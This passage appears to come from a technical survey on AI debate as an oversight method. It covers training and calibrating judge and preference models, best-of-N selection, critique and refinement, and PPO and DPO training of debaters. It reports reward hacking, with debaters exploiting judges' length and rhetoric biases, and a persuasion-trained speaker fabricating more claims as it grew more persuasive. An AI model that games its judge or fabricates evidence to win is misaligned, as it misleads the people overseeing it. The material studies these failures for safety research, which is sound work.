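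After tuning, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both kinds. The probability it gave to the winner's name was better calibrated than the confidence it had been trained to write as a number. Before tuning, the name probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1. Their calibration probably improved because learning to predict the name minimises the same loss as the Bradley-Terry method, the negative log-probability of the recorded verdict. If people split 70 to 30 on a certain kind of transcript, this loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 70%.

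The researchers used only the opening speeches from the consultancies of Khan and colleagues, but the human verdicts they used as labels came two speeches later. They argue that the later verdicts are more accurate and that extra rounds had changed accuracy little. That is a fair defence if the aim is a judge who finds the right answer, but the mismatch adds noise when predicting people's verdicts, since the human may have reacted to something the model never read.

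Arnesen and colleagues measure accuracy against the correct answers, so the improvement doesn't show how often the tuned judge would agree with a human on a new debate. The judge may also have generalized poorly to new speakers. The consultants in its training data were people and GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers then tested it on speeches from a consultant built on a small model, Llama 3 8B, which they had trained to imitate earlier debaters and consultants. The judge sided with this consultant only 36% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would do so about 50% of the time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new consultant argued worse or the judge distrusted an unfamiliar style.

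Khan and colleagues tuned a judge on correct answers instead. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, on 569 samples from the human debates, and it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic. Its accuracy fell when they also trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. They deleted the judge's last question from each transcript because judges often wrote things like "I'm leaning towards A". Without this precaution, a model trained on transcripts in which the judge speaks will learn to find the verdict in the text rather than predict it.

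### What each scorer predicts

Papers use the terms "judge", "reward model" and "preference model" for scorers with quite different targets. The table lists the target in each of the main studies.

| Study | Scorer | What it predicts | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | The verdict on a debate or consultancy, with confidence | Human judges |
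| Wang and colleagues | Statistical model of topics and style | The winner of a public debate | Audience votes |
| Kornilova and colleagues | Item response model | The side that a given voter favours | Website votes |
| *Detecting Winning Arguments* | Prompted strategy ratings and a small trained network | A listener's opinion after reading an argument | Human ratings |
| Khan and colleagues, judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | The correct answer | The dataset |
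| Khan and colleagues, preference model | GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | The answer that the model itself chooses | The prompt |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Gemma 4, prompted | The better of two arguments | The prompt |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* | Language model, prompted | How far a message moves the model itself | The prompt |

The scorers in the last three rows use no human judgment beyond what the language model absorbed in its general training. They may still agree with people, but someone has to test whether they do.

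### Testing on new questions, judges and debaters

Testing the model requires verdicts it did not train on, and it matters which ones the builder holds out. If questions about the same story appear in both the training and test data, the model can use what it learned about the plot in training. Arnesen and colleagues removed every test question that shared a story with a training transcript, which left 433 questions. A builder can instead hold out all the verdicts of certain judges, to test whether the model can predict the decisions of judges it has not seen. Holding out debaters tests whether the scores stay accurate when the style of argument changes, which matters most if the model will later score debaters who are still in training.

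The story debates had so few judges that holding some out would show little. *This House Debates AI*, a newer paper by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, reports more verdicts per debate. It covers 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate independently, picking a winner and giving scores from 0 to 100 on eleven dimensions. The resulting 500 verdicts are too few to train a large model but enough to test one usefully.

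### How much agreement is possible

People disagree about arguments, and this limits how well any model can do. If 65% of people prefer argument A, a perfect model predicts A and still mismatches 35% of them. Two randomly chosen people will agree with each other even less often, since they agree only when both prefer A or both prefer B:

$$0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$$

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56% of the time, and an average of 65% of annotators sided with the majority. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.118. A prompted language model picked the same argument as the majority 72% of the time.

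The gap between 72% and 56% doesn't show that the model judged better than people, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. Averaging removes some of the noise. A fairer test is to take one person out of the group and compare how well that person and the model agree with the rest. The model did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons. This is good evidence that it had learned the common taste in arguments, although its choices correlated only moderately (0.49) with the share of people who preferred each argument.

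The majority vote of a small panel is an unreliable guide to what most people prefer. If 65% of all people prefer argument A, a panel of five will still favour B about 24% of the time. Even a perfect model would match such panels on only about 76% of pairs with this split, so a test score of 76% could mean that there was nothing left to learn.

### How well language models match people

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models on online debates with recorded votes. The models had to tell strong arguments from weak ones and predict the views of particular voters from their traits. They did about as well as people on the same tasks, and the combined predictions of several models were better than people's.

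The next year's evidence was much less favourable. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that models agreed with people at close to chance level when they evaluated whole debate dialogues. The scores a model gave for argument quality also did not predict which side it named as the winner. A developer who uses the scores as a training reward and the verdicts as a test could therefore find that the two conflict.

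De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues published the most detailed recent results in October 2026. They drew 15,000 pairs from the short arguments that Gretz and colleagues had collected for IBM, with both arguments in a pair on the same topic. Human annotators had already scored each argument's quality, so the researchers knew which argument in a pair people liked better and by how much. They prompted two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4, which they call 4B and 31B, to compare each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as resolved if the model chose the same argument both times.

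On resolved pairs, the small model chose the argument that people rated higher 78.5% of the time and the large one 80.4%. Almost all of the variation in accuracy came from how strongly people preferred one argument. The models were right only 55% and 57% of the time when the human scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 93% and 95% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.75. A single average can therefore reflect the choice of pairs more than the quality of the model. Two drafts from one debater usually resemble the close pairs, on which the models do little better than guessing.

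In a smaller check against three experts, the large model's rankings of arguments agreed with each expert's about as closely as the experts' rankings agreed with one another. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.47 between the model and the experts, and 0.43 to 0.55 between experts.

Better models may explain some of the gap between these results and those of 2025. The task is also far easier, because the IBM arguments are only a sentence or two long and have no opponent. Their scores also don't measure whether anyone was persuaded, so good agreement with them doesn't show that a model can predict who wins a three-round debate full of quotations.

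Agreement among models cannot replace a comparison with people. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models often agree strongly when they judge debates, but part of this agreement comes from models of the same family, which share training data. The accuracy estimated from this consensus did not reliably match the competition's official results.

### Swapping the order

A model that reads both arguments together can favour whichever comes first or is labelled A. Swapping the arguments reveals this bias. If a model gives an argument a probability of 80% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, its verdict has changed even though the content is the same, and the average, 55%, summarises its preference better than either figure. Khan and colleagues judged every debate in both orders for this reason. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most affected of their judges.

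De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call such a reversal a presentation flip. The small Gemma model flipped on 35% of close pairs and still flipped on 23% of the pairs where people's preference was strongest. The large model flipped on 17% of close pairs and under 3% of the pairs with the strongest preference. The small model left a third of all pairs unresolved, and the large one about a tenth.

The accuracy figures exclude these unresolved pairs, which makes the two models look more alike than they are. If a coin toss decided every unresolved pair, the small model would agree with the human judges about 69% of the time and the large one about 77%. Builders comparing scorers need both the accuracy on resolved pairs and the share of pairs left unresolved.

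The small model also became less consistent after the researchers trained it to write better arguments with itself as the judge. It left 47% of pairs unresolved, up from 34% before the training. On the pairs it resolved both before and after, its agreement with people did not change.

Larger models aren't always less sensitive to speaking order. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had models judge debates about Covid and climate change. GPT-4o was a stronger judge than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, but its judgments depended more on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

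The order of the arguments also affects people's verdicts. If the human judges always read the two sides in the same order, a model that accurately predicts their verdicts should reproduce any advantage that order gave. The swap test is clearest when the judges saw the sides in random order, because the model then has no order effect to learn from their verdicts.

### Comparing the model with a word count

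The simplest scorer picks the argument with more words. If it gets 60% of human verdicts right and a trained model gets 63%, training has improved accuracy very little. Measuring accuracy separately on the pairs where people preferred the shorter argument also helps, because a model that has only learned to reward length will do worse than chance on them.

Prompted judges reward length. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. Before this, they could not tell whether a change to their debating method had made the arguments better or just wordier. Afterwards, they rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

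Instead of setting a fixed limit, the builder can penalize length. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtracted from each score an amount proportional to how many standard deviations the answer's length was above its group's average. If the average answer has 200 tokens and the standard deviation is 40, an answer with 280 tokens loses two units, and one with 160 gains one. The builder has to choose the size of the unit. If it is too large, the model will penalize arguments whose extra length comes from additional evidence.

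A debater can make more arguments without exceeding a word limit. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 judge models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on legal disputes between AI advocates. With 15 of them, the advocate who made more arguments won more often. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 with little reasoning sided more often with the advocate who made fewer. Argument count is therefore another baseline worth testing, but a correction for it that suits one judge model may be wrong for another.

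### Checking the probabilities

A model can rank arguments well and still be badly calibrated. To test this, a builder collects the debates in which the model gave one side about a 70% chance of winning and checks whether that side won about 70% of the time. The Brier score summarizes the accuracy of the predictions as the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a side wins and $y$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

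"Won" can mean that a side convinced the human judge or that it was correct. The two can differ because the most confident judges in the story debates were overconfident, and a model that copied them would be too. Studies of judge models usually report calibration against the correct answers, but for a preference model, calibration against human verdicts matters first.

Khan and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo with their human judges on the same transcripts. The humans were underconfident in debates, and the model was overconfident. In some cases, swapping the two answers reversed the model's choice, but it remained more than 98% confident.

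A model that is merely overconfident is easy to correct by dividing every score difference by a constant, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out verdicts. With a constant of 2, a score difference of 3 gives the higher-scoring argument an 82% chance of winning instead of 95%. The division doesn't change the ranking of the arguments, so it can't help a model that scores the wrong arguments higher.

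### Arguments that move models but not people

Every test so far uses ordinary arguments, so a model that passes may still fail on strange ones. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested models on 27,756 persuasive arguments with controlled changes of stance. A bare assertion that fits what the model learned in training can score higher than a well-made argument for the opposite view, even when the model is told to judge only the rhetoric. Inflated ratings of this kind made up 88% of the failures that the researchers analysed. In a debate, a prompted scorer may therefore favour one answer before it has read either side. The hidden-story task limits this bias because models know little about the stories, but most questions that people care about lack this safeguard.

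Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that language models prompted to play the listener in a conversation moved more, on average, for a single repeated sentence than for GPT-5's arguments. The sentence said only that the proposition was true or that it was false, and the comparison covered 27 propositions. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, one simulated listener's belief score started at about 3%. GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%, while the repeated sentence raised it to 92%.

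The researchers also built a simulated listener that explicitly tracks several related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule. The repeated sentence changed its beliefs less than GPT-5's arguments did. The researchers expect people to respond the same way, but they tested the repeated sentence only on simulated listeners.

On ordinary conversations, the two kinds of listener were about equally accurate. Moore and colleagues compared the listeners' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the listener with explicit beliefs and 0.145 for the plain prompted one. Using one person to predict another gave an average error of 0.151. The prompted listener would have seemed adequate if this had been the only test.

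The choice of listener mattered much more when the researchers ranked speakers. They ranked the repeated sentence against five leading language models. It came last with the listener that tracked beliefs, second with the plain prompted listener, and first with a prompted listener that had also received a description of the related beliefs.

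## Using the score to select and train arguments

A developer can use a preference score without changing the debater by having it write or revise several drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. The developer can also train the debater to write high-scoring arguments. Selection adds computation to every speech, whereas training takes a lot of computation once and little afterwards.

### Best-of-N

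In best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N drafts and submits the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues did this with their prompted scorer, GPT-4-Turbo. Each round of a debate has five steps:

1. The debater, which can read the story, writes N drafts. The developer raises the temperature, a setting for randomness, so that the drafts differ.
2. A program removes the debater's private notes and checks the quotations.
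3. The program adds each draft to the transcript so far, along with a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. The scorer, which can't see the story, reads this transcript and predicts A or B. The draft's score is the log-probability of the letter for the debater's own side.
5. The draft with the highest score enters the debate.

The dummy reply stands in for the opponent's speech, which doesn't exist yet because both debaters write at the same time. A developer could instead generate drafts for both sides and score every pairing, but with 16 drafts per side that takes 256 readings, compared with 32 using the dummy reply.

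In one example from Khan and colleagues, a debater argued that a story's narrator did not see a con man named Gorb as a hero. Two of its drafts had log-probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048, or probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both look like near-certain winners because the dummy opponent offers no evidence. The probabilities are therefore poor forecasts of the real debate, but selection uses only the drafts' order, which is the same whether they are ranked by probability, log-probability or log-odds.

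How much the best score rises with N depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose they follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the mean. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one draft scores below $x$, the chance that all N do is $\Phi(x)^N$. With $\phi$ as the normal density, the expected best score is

$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \phi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

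| Drafts | Expected best score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 |

Each doubling costs twice as much as the previous one and adds less.

The judge's actual reaction will improve by less than the score does. If the score and the reaction are jointly normal with a correlation of $\rho$, choosing the best of N raises the expected reaction by $\rho E_N$ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 16 gains 0.88 standard deviations, less than the best of 4 would gain with a perfect scorer. Improving the scorer can therefore help more than adding drafts. Khan and colleagues got their largest gains when the scorer and the judge were the same model.

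The gain from choosing the highest-scoring of N drafts also depends on how much the drafts' scores vary. Khan and colleagues found that scores varied much more among drafts for the wrong answer than among those for the right one. If one side's standard deviation is twice as large, the same N raises that side's best score by twice as much. Judges in these debates still became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

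Word limits add to the computation. Khan and colleagues generated three candidates for every draft they needed, so that enough would meet the limits. With N = 16, a three-round debate requires generating 288 candidates and scoring 96 of them to produce six speeches.

Best-of-N suits a developer who can't train the debater, or who wants to find out whether raising the score helps before training it. Putting example debates in the prompt takes less compute, but Khan and colleagues found that it did little for Claude 2.1, and best-of-8 worked much better. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves whole debate strategies instead of choosing among drafts, and measures persuasiveness by win rate after the debaters swap sides.

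### Critique and refinement

Selection can't add anything that is missing from every draft. If all 16 drafts omit the best quotation, the selected draft will too. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested critique and refinement, in which a second model suggests improvements.

The debater starts with one draft, or with the best of several. A critic model that can read the story then writes multiple critiques, each limited to 150 words and two bullet points. A preference model predicts whether each critique is helpful (Y or N), and the log-probability it assigns to Y is the critique's score. The debater receives the highest-scoring critique and revises its argument. If it writes several revisions, the scorer used for best-of-N picks the most persuasive.

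The preference model that picks the critique predicts whether the critique will help the debater, not whether the revised argument will persuade the judge, so a critique that looks sensible can still lead to a worse speech. A developer could test each critique by the revised speeches it leads to, but with eight critiques and four revisions for each, that would take 32 revisions instead of four.

Four drafts, eight critiques and four revisions add up to 16 texts and 16 scores, the same as best-of-16 before counting any extra candidates for word limits. Critique and refinement also takes longer, because each stage must wait for the previous one. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were less persuasive with critique and refinement than with best-of-N, and suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. Their algorithm may also lose good drafts, since it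 chooses only among the revisions. Keeping the original draft in the final comparison would take almost no extra computation, because it already has a score.

The critic also caused problems. It sometimes asked the debater with the wrong answer for evidence that didn't exist, and the debater conceded. When critiques had five bullet points, debaters tried to follow all of them and ignored the word limit. Debaters with the wrong answer were also more likely to mention the critique, which could have revealed to the judge which side was wrong, so the researchers rejected any speech containing the word "critique".

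These critics were models from 2023, and a stronger critic might change the comparison. The method makes most sense when the drafts share a flaw that the critic can identify and the debater can fix.

### Reinforcement learning

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate with reinforcement learning. The same model wrote one argument for each answer to a question about a hidden story, without seeing the other argument. A judge model read both, and its logits for the letters A and B determined the rewards. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two logits, the rewards for arguments $a$ and $b$ were

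$$R_A = (\ell_A - \ell_B) + m(a), \qquad R_B = (\ell_B - \ell_A) + m(b)$$

Here $m$ is the score from a general preference model, which rates each argument as a response to its prompt. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the judge gives A a probability of 82%. Before adding $m$, the first argument gets 1.5 and the second gets $-1.5$.

The first part of the reward alone would make the game zero-sum, but the second part lets both debaters gain at once by writing text that the general model rates highly. In further experiments, training on the logit difference alone gave similar results, so this extra score was unnecessary. Dropping it also leaves the debater one less learned score to exploit.

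The researchers trained the debater with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes the words of an argument more likely if the argument received a higher reward than expected, and less likely if the reward was lower. PPO also limits how far a single update can change the model. In a second version of the experiment, they trained the judge at the same time, on the correct answers rather than on human verdicts.

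Reinforcement learning requires access to the debater's weights and a judge that can supply verdicts throughout training. The Anthropic team used 1,586 training questions. After training, the debater needs only one draft per speech, whereas best-of-16 needs 16. Training is therefore the better choice for a model that will write many speeches. It is also better when the goal is to change how the model answers without a debate. A developer can also combine the methods. In the Anthropic experiment, training and best-of-N both raised Elo ratings, and their gains added up.

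### Training on pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO because it is easier to implement and tune. DPO takes two speeches for the same side in the same situation and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Their rewards came from the judge model they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

The debater was again Llama 3 8B. It first learned to imitate speeches, including 564 from human debates and 2,010 that Khan and colleagues had selected with best-of-32, and then trained with a different selection method.

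DPO compares the debater $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy from before this stage of training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For speeches $y_0$ and $y_1$ written in situation $x$, it calculates an implied preference:

$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_0|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}\right)$$

If the debater has become more likely to write $y_0$ and less likely to write $y_1$, $P_\theta$ is above 50%. A larger $\beta$ keeps the debater closer to the frozen copy.

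Standard DPO treats the better speech as better with certainty. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use the size of the difference too, so they set a target based on the judge's expected probability for the debater's side after each speech, $r_0$ and $r_1$:

$$P = \sigma(\gamma r_0 - \gamma r_1)$$

The loss is then

$$L = -P \ln P_\theta - (1-P)\ln(1-P_\theta) - \alpha \ln \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

where $y_w$ is the speech with the higher reward. The first two terms pull the implied preference towards the target. The last gives the debater a small push to make the better speech more likely in absolute terms, since it could otherwise satisfy the first two by making both speeches less likely. The paper prints this last term as $+\alpha\pi_\theta(y_w)$, which would have the opposite effect when minimised. The version here is the usual form of the supervised loss that the paper describes.

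For debate, the researchers set $\gamma = 7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.005$. If one speech leaves the judge at 70% and the other at 50%, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%. Ignoring the small last term, the loss is lowest when the debater's odds of writing the first speech rather than the second are about 16 times the frozen copy's. If the speeches leave the judge at 52% and 50%, the target is 53% and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, whereas standard DPO would treat both pairs the same.

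Using the judge's probability or its log-odds as the reward made no difference to best-of-N, but the choice does affect training. Moving a judge from 50% to 60% raises the probability by 0.10 and the log-odds by 0.41, while moving the judge from 90% to 99% raises them by 0.09 and 2.40. Anthropic's logit difference is a log-odds reward, so it gives debaters a large reward for making a convinced judge even surer. Arnesen and colleagues compared probability, log-odds, log-probability and plain winner labels as rewards, after one round of training each. Debaters trained on plain labels lost to all three of the others. The debater trained on the probability was the strongest, winning 58% of its debates against the log-odds version.

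### Giving credit to a single speech

A debater makes several speeches before the judge gives a verdict. Working out how much each speech contributed to the outcome is the credit assignment problem. The 2023 Anthropic experiment avoided it by allowing only one speech per side.

Arnesen and colleagues used two-turn debates, so they needed to separate the opening speech from the second one. They picked one debater as the target and had it write two versions of every speech. The opponent wrote one opening, which was used in both versions of the debate. Each version then split again at the second turn, producing four transcripts for the judge.

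Suppose the target is defending the answer that a family is travelling to make money. One opening quotes the grandfather boasting about his fortune, and the other makes the same claim without a quotation. The judge might give these probabilities to the target's answer:

| Opening speech | Second speech | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| With quotation | First version | 90% |
| With quotation | Second version | 50% |
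| Without quotation | First version | 60% |
| Without quotation | Second version | 40% |

An opening's score is the average of the two verdicts that follow it, so the opening with the quotation scores 70% and the one without scores 50%. A second speech appears in only one transcript, so its score is that transcript's verdict. The tree yields three training pairs:

- The two openings differ by 20 points, so the target preference for the one with the quotation is 80%.
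- The second speeches that follow the quotation differ by 40 points, for a target of 94%.
- The other two second speeches differ by 20 points, for a target of 80%.

If the researchers had sampled only the two middle transcripts and scored every speech by the verdict on its transcript, the opening with the quotation would have scored 50% and the one without it 60%. The debater would have learned to leave out the quotation because a poor second speech happened to follow the better opening.

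Two verdicts are still a small sample. Suppose the better opening is worth 10 points more on average, but verdicts vary with a standard deviation of 15 points depending on what follows. The two-verdict averages will put the openings in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Comparing second speeches is cleaner because the two transcripts are otherwise identical.

The number of transcripts doubles with each turn, so a debate with five turns would need 32 transcripts and yield 31 pairs. With two turns, Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions in each of two training rounds, which took about 20,000 verdicts in total. By comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments over their entire project. Training on this scale would probably be impractical with human judges instead of a model.

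This method suits a developer who prefers to generate debates in large batches and train on each batch, since PPO needs new debates continually.

### When the opponent is learning too

A debater trained on a model that reads its argument alone has a fixed target. In a debate, the reward for a speech also depends on the reply. Suppose the judge's probability for the debater's answer is as follows:

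| Debater's speech | Opponent repeats its own case | Opponent checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bold claim, partial quotation | 80% | 20% |
| Modest claim, full quotation | 60% | 55% |

The bold claim is better against an opponent that never checks. Best-of-N with a dummy reply would probably pick it, since the dummy never checks. But checking lowers the debater's chances in both rows, so an opponent in training will learn to do it. Once the opponent checks more than about 36% of the time, the modest claim becomes the better choice.

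Debate training therefore aims for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the table, this is where one side makes the modest claim and its opponent checks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if the answering model answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium.

This also makes old training data less reliable. In their second round, Arnesen and colleagues trained on both the new pairs and those from the first round, whose scores reflected how well each speech did against a weaker opponent. Keeping the old pairs gives the model more data, but it may learn from some of them to make speeches that no longer work.

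### Newer training methods

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, presents the most developed recent method. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticises the solution as "Bob". A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers prompted this judge but never trained it, so the rewards involve no human verdicts.

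The judge votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, $r$, and Bob's is $1 - r$. If Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Counting votes suits a judge that reasons at length before answering, because the probability of its final verdict mostly reflects the reasoning it has already written.

Kenton and colleagues assign credit with a method that takes less compute than a full tree. They choose one turn at random and generate the debate up to that point once. The model then writes several responses at the chosen turn, and each version continues to a verdict. Only these responses affect the training update. With eight responses, for example, a debate of any length needs eight transcripts. The drawback is that each update trains only one turn, and each response gets only one continuation.

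The opponent has to keep learning for this to work. In early experiments with fixed critics, debate did no better than training Alice against the judge alone. The researchers also tried showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution. Comparing two arguments evidently doesn't replace having one side criticise the other.

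In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers then set a limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words depending on the experiment, and reduced the reward more the further a critique exceeded it.

Since Alice and Bob train together, a steady win rate could mean that both are learning or that neither is. To tell the difference, the researchers had Alice debate versions of Bob saved slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%.

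Debate training took more steps than the single-player version. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Separate models for the two roles would not interfere with each other, but they would need twice the memory. A developer can first check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which takes fewer resources. According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only when this is true.

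Other recent work trains a single speaker against a simulated listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response with others written for the same prompt. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded the speaker only for the listener's final change of belief, and the speaker fabricated more claims as it became more persuasive.

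*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) instead gives a reward after every turn. The listener model writes its visible reply, and a second pass measures its belief. The reward is the change in belief since the previous turn. If the belief goes from 30% to 50%, then 45%, then 70%, the three turns get 20, −5 and 25 points. These add up to 40, the same total as a single reward at the end, but the speaker also learns which turn lowered the belief. This method needs only one conversation, whereas Arnesen and colleagues needed a tree of them. However, a turn that sets up a later argument gets little reward by itself, so training also has to count the rewards that follow it.

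## Why a persuasive argument need not be a true one

A preference score estimates how likely a particular kind of judge is to accept an argument, so the argument's truth affects the score only as far as it affects the judge. Even a judge model trained on correct answers can learn to rely on cues that merely accompanied those answers in its training data.

Being right often helps a debater persuade, because a debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it, and the opponent then has to explain that passage away. But judges also respond to fluent prose, a confident tone, length, and quotations that stop just before an inconvenient line, and a debater can use all of these to argue for either answer.

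### Two parts of persuasiveness

One way to separate these influences is to write the log-odds that the judge accepts a speaker's answer as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = c\,t + r$$

Here $c$ is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, $t$ measures how much being right helps an argument persuade, and $r$ measures the effect of rhetoric, meaning anything that persuades whether or not the answer is right. Real arguments don't divide neatly into these two parts, and the numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

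Suppose a lone consultant defends the right answer half the time, with $t = 0.5$ and no rhetoric. The judge accepts right answers 62% of the time and wrong ones 38% of the time, so her accuracy is 62%. The consultant then learns to add 2 units of rhetoric to every speech, and the judge now accepts 92% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones. This raises the consultant's success rate from 50% to 87% but lowers the judge's accuracy to 55%. A preference model that predicted this judge perfectly would give the new speeches higher scores.

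In a debate, the judge weighs one side against the other. If she does this by subtracting one pull from the other, the log-odds that she picks the right answer are

$$(t + r_R) - (-t + r_W) = 2t + r_R - r_W$$

where $r_R$ and $r_W$ are the rhetoric on the right and wrong sides.

| Rhetoric on the right side | Rhetoric on the wrong side | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% |
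| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 27% |

When both debaters gain the same 2 units from rhetoric, the gains cancel, but neither can safely give up its rhetoric. If only the debater with the right answer does so, accuracy falls to 27%.

Rhetoric may well help the wrong side more, because a dishonest debater can sound certain even where the story is ambiguous and an honest one would have to admit it. Selecting the highest-scoring drafts can widen this advantage. Khan and colleagues saw a wider spread of scores among drafts for the wrong answer. If that spread were all rhetoric, with a standard deviation of 2 units on the wrong side and 1 on the right, best-of-16 selection would add about 3.5 units to the wrong side and 1.8 to the right, and accuracy would drop from 73% to 32%.

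Their judges became more accurate. Either the wrong side's higher scores didn't make it more persuasive to the judges, or selection also found better evidence for the right side, which raises $t$. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 1 would lift accuracy from 73% to 88%. Training debaters to win therefore helps the judge only if it improves the evidence more than it increases the wrong side's rhetorical advantage.

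### Why competition might favour the truth

A good opponent can make rhetoric backfire as well as match it, but the calculation only allows for matching. If one debater cuts a quotation short and the other supplies the next line, the quotation counts against the debater who used it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second objects to a single call to an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check the version number, which the first system can't change by writing well.

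Lies may also get harder to maintain as a debate goes on. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, imagine two debaters disagreeing about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, with a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits its speaker to further claims about the picture, until one debater contradicts an earlier statement or says something that a single pixel can settle. An honest debater can stay consistent just by describing the real picture, but a liar has to invent one that fits everything said so far.

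The best argument that competition ties persuasiveness to truth is that the judge only has to recognise a flaw once the opponent has pointed it out, rather than find it herself. Arnesen and colleagues provide some experimental support, since the accuracy of their judge, a model fine-tuned on human verdicts, rose as debaters trained to win but showed no such trend for consultants. The argument depends on an opponent who can find the flaw, enough time to explain it, and a judge who responds correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly requires honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters, including when their computing power is limited.

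### How much time the truth needs

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct whenever both debaters play optimally. They study this in a simplified game called feature debate, where the world is a long list of facts. In each of $N$ rounds, each debater reveals one fact, and they never lie because the judge could check. The judge updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and rewards each debater for how close their answer is to her final belief.

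If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. If it depends on even one more fact, this is no longer guaranteed, and the worst-case error is as large as possible.

Suppose the question is whether all ten bolts on a machine are tight, and they are. The honest debater has to show the judge every bolt, one per round, while the opponent can talk about something else. If the judge thinks each unseen bolt is as likely to be loose as tight, then after five rounds she gives the true answer a probability of 3%. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

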